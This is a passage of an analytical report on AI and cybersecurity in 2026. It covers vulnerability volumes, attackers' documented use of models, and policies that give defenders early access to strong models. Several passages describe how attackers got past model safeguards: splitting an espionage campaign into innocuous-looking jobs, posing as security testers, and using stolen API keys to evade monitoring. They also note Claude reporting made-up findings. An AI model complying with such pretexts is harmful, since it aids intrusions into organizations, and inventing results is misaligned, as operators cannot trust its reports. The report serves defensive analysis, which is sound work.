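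By October 26 attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of the feared mass exploitation. Wiz saw few attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked on any target, though some of its partners had private ones that worked on several. In the most serious known case, the security company Dream found traces of what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers. One of the affected networks had links to the US government.

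In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. A technical explanation in Tsai's collection gives some support to the view that it had. The exploit needed the server's memory to be arranged in a particular way, which is easy to achieve on a quiet test machine but not on a busy site where other visitors keep changing it. If that is the main reason so little happened, luck played a part, and a more reliable exploit could have done far more damage. But people also patched quickly. The hosting company DreamHost, for instance, updated its whole network, which protected customers who had never heard of the flaw. Nobody has determined how much each factor limited the damage, and the people who took their sites offline on October 21 could not have known how unreliable the exploit would be.

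### The volume of flaws in 2026

PHP2Shell accounted for only two of the more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that public databases had recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The French technology site Clubic gave these totals in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, and reported that the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit stayed near 1.4%.

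When the total number of flaws grows, a steady share means that attackers use more of them. A share of 1.4% is 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, but would be fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total. If attackers had been able to use only a fixed number of flaws each year, the share would have halved. The share could also rise later, since attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws.

Organizations with too many fixes to install usually start with the flaws that attackers seem most likely to exploit. AI makes those predictions less reliable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of them and gained full control with one that had the lowest rating.

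According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume. The company bundles the fixes into a few updates, so customers don't have to install each one separately. Most of the extra work falls on Microsoft, which has the resources to do it.

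Many maintainers can't fix flaws quickly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found, including those from Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to its strongest models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports on a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. The true share may be higher if some maintainers fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and it should rise as they work through the reports, but it would have to rise a long way to reach even half. At least attackers have no published fix to study when a flaw is unfixed, so they still have to find the flaw themselves.

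### Who installs fixes last

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone call companies that neglect basic security "trailing-edge organizations." These companies are slow to install fixes partly out of inertia and partly out of reasonable calculation. A small manufacturer that has never been attacked sees little benefit in stopping work to update its computers, and it was often right about this when skilled attackers were scarce.

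Other organizations want to install fixes but can't do it quickly. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices, industrial control systems and internet-connected household devices. Many of these get updates only during fixed maintenance periods or from the manufacturer, and some have to run without interruption. A hospital can't take a scanner out of service whenever a fix appears, nor can it go partly offline for a few hours, as the BBC did, while its staff catch up.

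Some servers have no fix to install. Webb (2026), in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix*, estimates that about 884,000 servers run versions of PHP so old that the project no longer repairs them. The servers' owners have to move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting a website that its developer abandoned years ago.

Volunteer maintainers can also delay fixes, even when users install them quickly. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read each report and try to reproduce it before judging it. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps group and check reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Extra money shortened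 the delay in this case, since the PHP Foundation says that without its funding several people could not have worked on PHP2Shell full time.

Murphy and Stone argue that slow organizations can't solve the problem by becoming as quick as today's best defenders, because attackers will have exploits sooner than they do now. A company that cut its patch gap from 60 days to 14 would have avoided WannaCry, but it would still be nearly two weeks too late for exploits like those Mythos Preview built in hours. Slow organizations probably need someone else to install fixes for them, as Mozilla does with Firefox's automatic updates and DreamHost did with PHP. That option doesn't exist for a machine whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

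### Whether the flood will pass

The figures for 2026 may mostly reflect a backlog. Software makers have left flaws in their code for decades, and AI has made it cheap to find them for the first time. Once defenders had removed the old flaws, they would only have new ones to fix.

Suppose a program has 100 old flaws, its developers add 10 a year, and each year they find and fix 90% of the flaws present. They would find 90 in the first year, 18 in the second and about 11 in the third. Someone who saw only the first year's figure would badly overestimate the long-run workload. The PHP2Shell flaws were more than ten years old, which is consistent with a backlog of this kind.

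The backlog could last much longer if each new model finds kinds of flaw that earlier ones missed, or if AI leads developers to write much more code. With 50 new flaws a year instead of 10, the developers in the example would still be finding about 50 in the third year. Xiao and colleagues think preventing flaws would be more durable, for instance by moving critical programs to safer languages. Rewriting old programs takes years, though.

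Annual totals can't show which account is right, because they don't separate flaws in old code from flaws in new code. If the backlog is clearing, a growing share of the flaws found should be in recent code, and the number found in old code should fall. Maintainers could test this more directly by scanning unchanged code every few months with the same model, and with each new model too. If the newer models also found little, the old flaws would be running out. A rise in duplicate reports would suggest the same, because independent searchers find the same flaws more often when few remain. The PHP team's count of rejected reports can't show such a rise yet, because it combines duplicates with reports that were wrong.

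Fixes can also fall behind even if the number of old flaws is finite. Two days after the PHP2Shell fixes came out, someone publicly disclosed another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code on a server. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that the project was still preparing its fix on November 19, nearly four weeks later. Clearing the backlog also makes things worse for the owners of machines that never get updates, because each old flaw becomes easier to use against them once someone else fixes it.

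## What attackers have done with widely available models so far

Criminals and state-backed groups used AI in real break-ins in 2026, and in some of them AI agents did most of the technical work. The added harm is much less clear, because some of these attackers would have broken in anyway. Most documented cases involve closed models, whose developers can see misuse, so these cases are weak evidence about downloadable models.

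### Capability, use and added harm

Capability is what a model can do in a test, use is what attackers actually do with it, and added harm is damage that would not have happened without the model. Evidence of capability is not evidence of harm, though people often treat it that way. For example, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. This result doesn't show that anyone has used GLM-5.3 to rob a company, or that a company robbed this way would have been safe without it.

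The total harm from attacks is roughly:

*harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × average loss*

A more capable model may add no harm if criminals don't need it. Sanabria argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that attackers avoid extra work, and that years-old flaws still give them plenty of victims. By September 2026, Sanabria had seen evidence that attackers used AI to improve phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but had seen no increase in the use of zero-days.

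An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a malicious web page and get people to visit it. After that, a thief has to find something valuable and turn it into money. If writing exploits took 10% of a gang's time, making that step instant would let the gang attack only 11% more often. The same people could attack ten times as often if AI did 90% of all their work.

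The number of attackers depends on willingness as well as skill. AI can supply the skill, but it does little to reduce the fear of prison or make ransoms easier to collect. Easier access to attack skills may therefore lead existing criminals to attack more without creating many new ones.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, and a handful of the attacks succeeded.

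The attackers wrote a program that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

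Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If that were also the share of staff time saved, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's output. It sometimes included made-up results, such as passwords that didn't work, and public information presented as important discoveries.

The campaign is strong evidence that attackers use AI, but weaker evidence that AI adds harm. State hackers were breaking into similar organizations long before they had AI, and this group might have reached some of the same victims without it. AI more clearly lowered the cost of running such a campaign. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic expected others to copy the method.

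### State and criminal attacks in 2026

Others did copy it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working. These are four of the cases:

| Attackers | What they used AI for | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | Running phishing campaigns, and rebuilding malware (malicious software) whenever security products detected it | More than 20 organizations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African government agency |
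| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in a mass theft of login tokens, which let a thief into an account without a password | Tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching security and network products for zero-days around the clock | About 50 organizations targeted; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
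| One French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) | Writing an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and managing agents that searched for other weaknesses | At least four websites broken into with the exploit; about 140,000 records taken from a political campaign platform |

The hacktivist's campaign is the best evidence of added harm, because one person ran it and Anthropic thinks it would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Russian group probably had the staff to attack its targets anyway, but its method weakens one of the defenders' advantages. When a security company learns to recognize a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to spend time and money on a replacement. This group's AI agents kept changing the malware until the security products no longer recognized it. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory,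 do this faster than defenders can write new detections.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical of misuse, so they can't show how common such attacks are. The attackers also used weaker models than the ones people were most worried about. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model by distillation.

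In May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* reported that Google had found an exploit that a criminal group wrote with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool. The group planned to attack many targets at once, but its own mistakes probably hindered it. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the discovery may have prevented the attack.

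*Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) quotes the company as finding that, by November, attackers were using AI to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on that flaw, with no human involvement. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks exploited unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, without relying on groundbreaking methods. This fits Sanabria's view that most attackers don't need new flaws.

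### What most banned attackers used AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, while 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. So most of these attackers used AI to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it to run them.

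The researchers also gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much damage was possible. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score measures how worrying a case looks, so an attack that never happened can still score highly.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but in principle it could explain all of it. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers used the service in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 10% of the low-risk group in both halves, but went from catching 5% of the higher-risk group to catching 13%, the higher-risk share of banned accounts would rise from a third to 57% without any change in the attackers.

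The kinds of activity changed too. Attempts to list the accounts on a system, which usually mean that the attacker is already inside, rose 8.9%, while the development of new tools fell 12%. Either a real move toward live attacks or better detection of activity inside networks could explain this pattern. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks. The effect on how often attacks happen remains uncertain, because better detection could also explain the growing evidence.

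### Predictions about a downloadable Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, several people predicted serious harm if attackers got a model like it. Lambert, an AI researcher who favors open models, later collected their statements. On April 7, Anthropic warned in its announcement of Project Glasswing that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicted on April 9 that Mythos would give attackers zero-days for essentially all software and that "It would be chaos." A day later, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

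Lambert had objected to the alarm from the start, though in April Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that the case against an open-weight Mythos was more nuanced than earlier arguments against open models, because computer systems were already a real target. In October, after GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month, Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos. Lambert argued that this would have caused more incidents and made the risk grow faster, but not jump to a new level.

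Weeks later, after PHP2Shell, a GitLab flaw and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Lambert still largely held this view. But Lambert was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected a costly change in how companies work with software, and gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability.

| Prediction | Time limit | Evidence by the end of October 2026 |
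|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: similar capabilities will soon spread | None | GLM-5.3 became downloadable in under five months |
| Anthropic: the consequences could be severe | None | More serious flaws and strained security staff, but no known collapse of essential services |
| Mowshowitz: a Mythos in attackers' hands would mean chaos | None | Disruption mostly for people who run large digital services, in Lambert's judgment |
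| Wiblin: it would be a disaster | None | No known disaster from a similar downloadable model |
| Lambert: a downloadable Mythos in April would have been roughly fine | None | Consistent with events so far, after two months with GLM-5.3 |

Anthropic was right that advanced cyber capabilities would spread. In the company's study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that attackers now have models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) gives the study's main figures in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, depending on the method.

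The predictions of harm are harder to judge because they were about April. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months later, after defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Someone who expected a disaster in April could credit this head start for the lack of one in September. But by VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The fewer flaws defenders had fixed by August, the better GLM-5.3's release indicates what would have happened if Mythos had been released in April, and the more its quiet first weeks support Lambert's view.

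Those weeks are still weak evidence, because nobody specified when the harm should appear. Suppose someone thought in August that a disaster had a 50% chance of following GLM-5.3's release. If they expected it to be equally likely to start at any time in the next year, one quiet month should lower their estimate only to 48%. If they expected it within two months, the same quiet month should lower it to 33%. Lambert's October argument therefore works well against predictions of immediate disaster but hardly affects predictions of a slow increase.

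The two sides might also agree about the damage but disagree about whether to call it fine. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals with open-weight models will do billions of dollars of damage, but describes this as a problem that society can respond to as it appears. Someone comparing that damage with human extinction may call it fine, but the owner of a company hit by ransomware probably wouldn't.

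In *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), published on September 4, the programmer jyn argued that GLM-5.3 Flash had put dangerous hacking ability on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. It will be easier to judge whether the alarm was justified in September 2027, when that year is up, than in October 2026, provided that people first agree on what would count as evidence. Total ransomware losses would be a useful measure, especially if the figures separated organizations that install fixes automatically from those that don't. A rise only among those that don't would suggest that attackers were exploiting published flaws faster, while a rise in both groups might have other causes, such as more zero-days or more attackers.

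### Attacks that leave no provider logs

None of the 2026 cases above clearly involved a model running on the attacker's own hardware. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, and that Lambert sees closed models' share of documented attacks, which is the majority, as a point in favor of open models. But attacks through closed models are also easier to document. Anthropic could reconstruct the espionage campaign because every request passed through its service. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home creates no such record, so the same attack would be much less likely to appear in a report about AI misuse.

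A victim can sometimes tell that AI was involved. The 2025 campaign made several requests a second at its peak, faster than a person could type them. But network traffic alone rarely identifies the model, and a skilled attacker can slow the requests down. Investigators would be more likely to identify the model if police seized the attacker's computer or the attacker left a server exposed. One ShinyHunters affiliate made this kind of mistake, revealing the address of a server used to prepare attacks and publishing the passwords to another.

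Timing also partly explains the absence. Anthropic's 2026 cases end in August, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. Earlier open-weight models were weaker, so attackers had good reason to prefer closed ones. Many didn't have to pay for them because they stole API keys, the secret codes that let a company's software use an AI service and charge the company's account. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

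Stolen keys also hide the attacker, since the requests appear to come from the key's owner. This makes a closed service less well supervised than it looks, so an attacker gains less by switching to a local model. But the provider can still cancel a stolen key, and its classifiers still check each request. Neither safeguard would apply to an attacker running an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview.

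Attackers may take months to make full use of such a model. Anthropic detected the AI-run espionage campaign in September 2025, and a lone hacktivist was working in a similar way by the spring of 2026, roughly six to eight months later. If GLM-5.3 follows the same pattern, its use by less skilled attackers would become common between late February and late April 2027, though this estimate is rough because it rests on one earlier case. The delay could be shorter now that people can download attack software that handles much of the coordination the espionage group had to build for itself. Reports of the damage would come later, because victims may take months to discover a break-in and some never disclose it.

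## Giving defenders the strongest models first

Anthropic deliberately gave some defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, which they had for almost five months before people could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills. This policy, called differential access, gives vetted defenders stronger models than everyone else, or gives them the models earlier. It is meant to shift the offense-defense balance by controlling who can use a model, without making the model weaker.

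A ban would keep the model from defenders too, and open release would give both sides the same tool at the same time. Complete secrecy would help little more than a ban, because nobody outside the developer could act on what the model found. Differential access still needs some secrecy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the program for Mythos Preview, describes three flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many others, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets it prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing anything to attackers now.

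### Matching access to the model and the defender

Developers can choose among three approaches, which become stricter as a model's hacking ability grows.

| Approach | Suitable models | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Modest hacking ability, or no better than what people can already download | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use the model too |
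| Manage Access | Strong enough to help a criminal noticeably | Several tiers of users, with fewer refusals for the most trusted | Checks are slow and favor large organizations |
| Deny by Default | Strong enough to give a small group the skills of a state | A few chosen defenders, sometimes only under supervision | Most defenders are unprepared if attackers get the skills some other way |

To judge a model's hacking ability, a developer can grade tasks by the expertise a person would need to do them, from a novice's up to a well-funded state agency's. The developer should then set restrictions according to the model's best skill rather than its average. A model that finds flaws at an apprentice's level but evades detection at a state agency's level needs the restrictions for state-level skills.

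The right approach also depends on the defender's maturity, meaning how well it can use the model and keep intruders away from it, and on how many people a break-in would harm. The maker of an operating system scores high on both. A water utility may serve a whole city but have only one person looking after its computers. Giving that utility a model that writes exploits would do little good and would create something worth stealing. The utility would gain more from a supplier that used the model on its behalf.

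### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 was close to Deny by Default. The company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

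The flaws the model found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148.

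Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported there as high or critical. By May 22, reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 91% to be real flaws and 62% to be high or critical. The model's ratings were therefore often too high, but if the unchecked reports are about as accurate as the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

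Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would get access, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. In August, Anthropic built the newer Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans business customers' code and recommends fixes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. On October 6, Anthropic replaced the invitation list with applications, which are open to anyone, including individuals. The current version, Mythos 5.2, costs Anthropic's customers about a third of the original Glasswing price.

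### OpenAI's Daybreak

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's program, Daybreak, began in May 2026 with three levels of access to GPT-5.5. By the fall, both OpenAI and Anthropic had tiers for defensive work and for offensive testing, such as breaking into a client's network with permission. The table is based on OpenAI's rules and those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
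|---|---|---|
| Defensive tier | Defense Access, for organizations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organizations and individuals |
| Strongest models in that tier | Includes Mythos 5.2, with adjusted safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| Offensive testing | Red Team Access, for organizations only | Daybreak Red, for organizations only |
| Most sensitive work | Specialized Access, which the US government helps to review | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval |

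The second row matters most to someone working alone. An open-source maintainer who passes Anthropic's checks can use its strongest model with fewer refusals, but OpenAI offers the same person fewer refusals only on older or weaker models.

OpenAI has put more resources into reaching small organizations. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promises $1 billion of subsidized access, training and support, which it aimed to use up within six months. Most of it is for water and power companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the pledge is credits, access and training rather than cash. OpenAI made the pledge on the same day as GPT-6 Astra came out, which it puts in its Critical category for hacking ability, so the intended recipients got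 help alongside the new model rather than before it.

### What a few months are worth

In April, Anthropic expected 6 to 18 months to pass before another company released a model with similar hacking skills, but one did so in less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was also generally available. Its public version had strict safeguards, so it reduced the defenders' lead but didn't end it. Defenders kept their lead over unsupervised users until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28.

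| Access from | Who | Time before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations | 143 days |
| June 2 | About 150 more | 87 days at most |
| October 6 | Anyone who passes the new checks | None (39 days after) |

A head start protects a given machine from a given flaw only if:

*days to find + days to verify + days to fix + days to install < head start*

Anthropic puts the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, which is probably too low, since maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws it had reported. Suppose a software maker takes 30 days to find a flaw, 30 to verify it and two weeks to fix it, and its customers take 60 days to install the fix. The whole process would take 134 days. A maker that joined in April would finish nine days early, and one that joined in June would finish 47 days late. If updates installed themselves within a week, the total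 would fall to 81 days and both makers would finish in time.

Defenders also renew their lead each time they get early access to a new model. Organizations that joined in October missed the head start on Mythos Preview, but they got Mythos 5.1, which downloadable models had not yet matched. A permanent program can therefore keep its members some months ahead, though they have to search their code again with each new model.

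An early search protects software to the extent that it finds the same flaws a later open-weight model would find. Firefox provides weak but discouraging evidence. Mozilla searched it with Mythos Preview in the spring, but in September it still contained a previously unknown flaw, which GLM-5.3 used in Epoch AI's test to break out of the browser's isolated process. Mythos may have missed the flaw, Mozilla may not have used the model to search that code, or a developer may have introduced the flaw later. Mozilla could determine which happened, and the answer would be worth publishing.

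### Testing the argument

The case for differential access has four premises:

1. Developers can tell defenders from attackers.
2. The defenders will use the time.
3. The benefit will reach people outside the program.
4. Attackers will have no equal tool in the meantime.

Microsoft can easily satisfy the first, but a two-person security firm would find it much harder. To get Red Team Access, a small firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A talented pair whose firm is less than a year old would not qualify this way. Individuals have to show a government photo ID, which excludes maintainers who want to stay pseudonymous.

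All of Anthropic's tiers also require security measures such as a second proof of identity at login. The requirement makes sense because an intruder who took over a member's account would also get the model, but it excludes many of the neglected companies that Murphy and Stone worry about. The checks are also better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for security companies, and a state could set up a real security company.

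Defenders used the time to find flaws, but they found them faster than they fixed them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better. Claude Security's users fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, which is generally available, so much of the benefit may not require a restricted model. Maintainers can use credits to have a model draft a fix, but somebody still has to read it and take responsibility for it.

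Whether outsiders benefit depends mostly on what members make. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, whereas a bank that repairs its internal software protects only itself and its customers. Anthropic chose new partners on this basis in June, estimating that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Outsiders who install updates late can end up worse off, because attackers can study each published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

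Security companies can also help organizations that lack direct access to the models. OpenAI counts more than 35 partner products and services that use its Daybreak models, so a hospital could benefit without applying for access itself. Anthropic lets approved firms use its model in security work for clients, as long as the clients receive only the finished results. Far fewer organizations get direct access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and even 100,000 would be 500 times the number in Glasswing after its June expansion.

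The fourth premise was only partly true even in the spring. Schneier links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found vulnerabilities as well as Mythos did if its user gave it more guidance. Skilled attackers can supply that guidance, so restrictions hold them back least. In June, two security companies found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It was still well behind at carrying out long attacks, and the premise held for those until late August.

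Once defenders lose their head start, the restrictions can hinder them more than attackers. A defender outside the early-access program gets refusals from the best closed models, while an attacker uses an open-weight model that refuses little. Hugging Face had this problem while investigating a breach. The defender can download the same model, but someone has to set it up, and a cautious employer may not allow it.

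### Who controls the list

A list of approved defenders gives power to whoever controls it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were Glasswing launch partners, so a smaller competitor had to compete with them without the model. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees a breach of its policies, and OpenAI warns that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval.

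Governments also have power over the list. In the spring, the White House urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organizations, Axios reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The June order on foreign nationals then led the company to cut off Mythos 5 for everyone. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and the US government takes part in approving who gets it, including European teams. This gives foreign governments a serious reason not to build their defenses around an American model.

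Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That would deal with the commercial conflict of interest, but the US government could still order an American company to switch the model off. Anthropic objected to the June order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that blocking a model should require a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. The same standard would be reasonable for a developer that turns applicants away.

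### The case for wide access

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that closed models with the strongest hacking skills should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Saxe relies on defenders' advantages in numbers, computing power and early testing, and also thinks they stand to gain more from AI than attackers, because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization it likes and a better model would add little. Saxe sees defenders as losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt new tools.

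This argument is strong for elite attackers but weaker for people who could not attack before. It also assumes that defenders are more eager than Murphy and Stone found. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed services, where they would be watched, but Anthropic's cases from 2026 show that many used them anyway. Those cases also support Saxe's argument, however, because Anthropic caught the attackers through monitoring.

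Saxe's second proposal is that American companies publish stronger open-weight models. If they don't, Saxe fears, much of the democratic world will run Chinese models with permission to execute commands on its servers, which would be like running an operating system that Beijing controlled. Saxe accepts that publishing would also give attackers more capabilities that nobody can monitor, but judges the supply-chain risk much greater. How much publishing would help attackers depends on how strong the new models are. An American model that only matched the best Chinese one would give attackers almost nothing new and give companies wary of Chinese models an alternative. A clearly better model would end the head start over attackers for defenders who were still fixing flaws. The first proposal doesn't depend on the second, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have moved toward the first since May.

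### Conditional release and withholding

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and otherwise share the model more narrowly or keep it closed. They reject a general rule for or against open weights. They think it is a mistake to wait for clear proof of harm, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. Their main worry about current practice is that there is no common standard, so one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

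Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by delaying publication of its weights for two weeks, but it did not make the release conditional in this sense. The company also opened a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The article quotes a researcher who knew of no earlier Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Fixing one serious flaw takes about two weeks, so few users can have had the fixes before the weights were published unless Z.ai had reported most of the flaws much earlier. A conditional release would have waited for a result instead of a date, such as maintainers fixing most of the serious flaws or outside testers failing to remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers later removed the safeguards fairly easily, so GLM-5.3 would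 probably have failed the second test.

The case for withholding the most dangerous models starts with the fact that a developer can later publish a model it wrongly withheld but cannot take back one it wrongly published. When a single successful attack could do enormous damage, even a small chance of having misjudged the model is a good reason to wait. A developer or government could still use a withheld model in-house to test other organizations' systems, so that those organizations learn their weaknesses without anyone outside handling the model.

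Withholding a model from general release gives defenders a head start only until a competitor releases a similarly capable one, which took less than five months for Mythos Preview. The head start ends even if only one developer releases such a model, and organizations that never had access then face the new capabilities unprepared. Withholding helps more when no other developer is close behind, or when governments hold all developers to the same rule.

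## Using AI systems to stop other AI systems

Defensive AI can remove flaws before an attack, filter what comes into a system, detect and investigate intrusions, and respond to them without waiting for a person. People are too slow to do some, but not all, of these jobs against automated attackers. The best evidence on how well AI does them comes from a real intrusion in July 2026 and two sets of contests in 2025.

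### Where people are too slow

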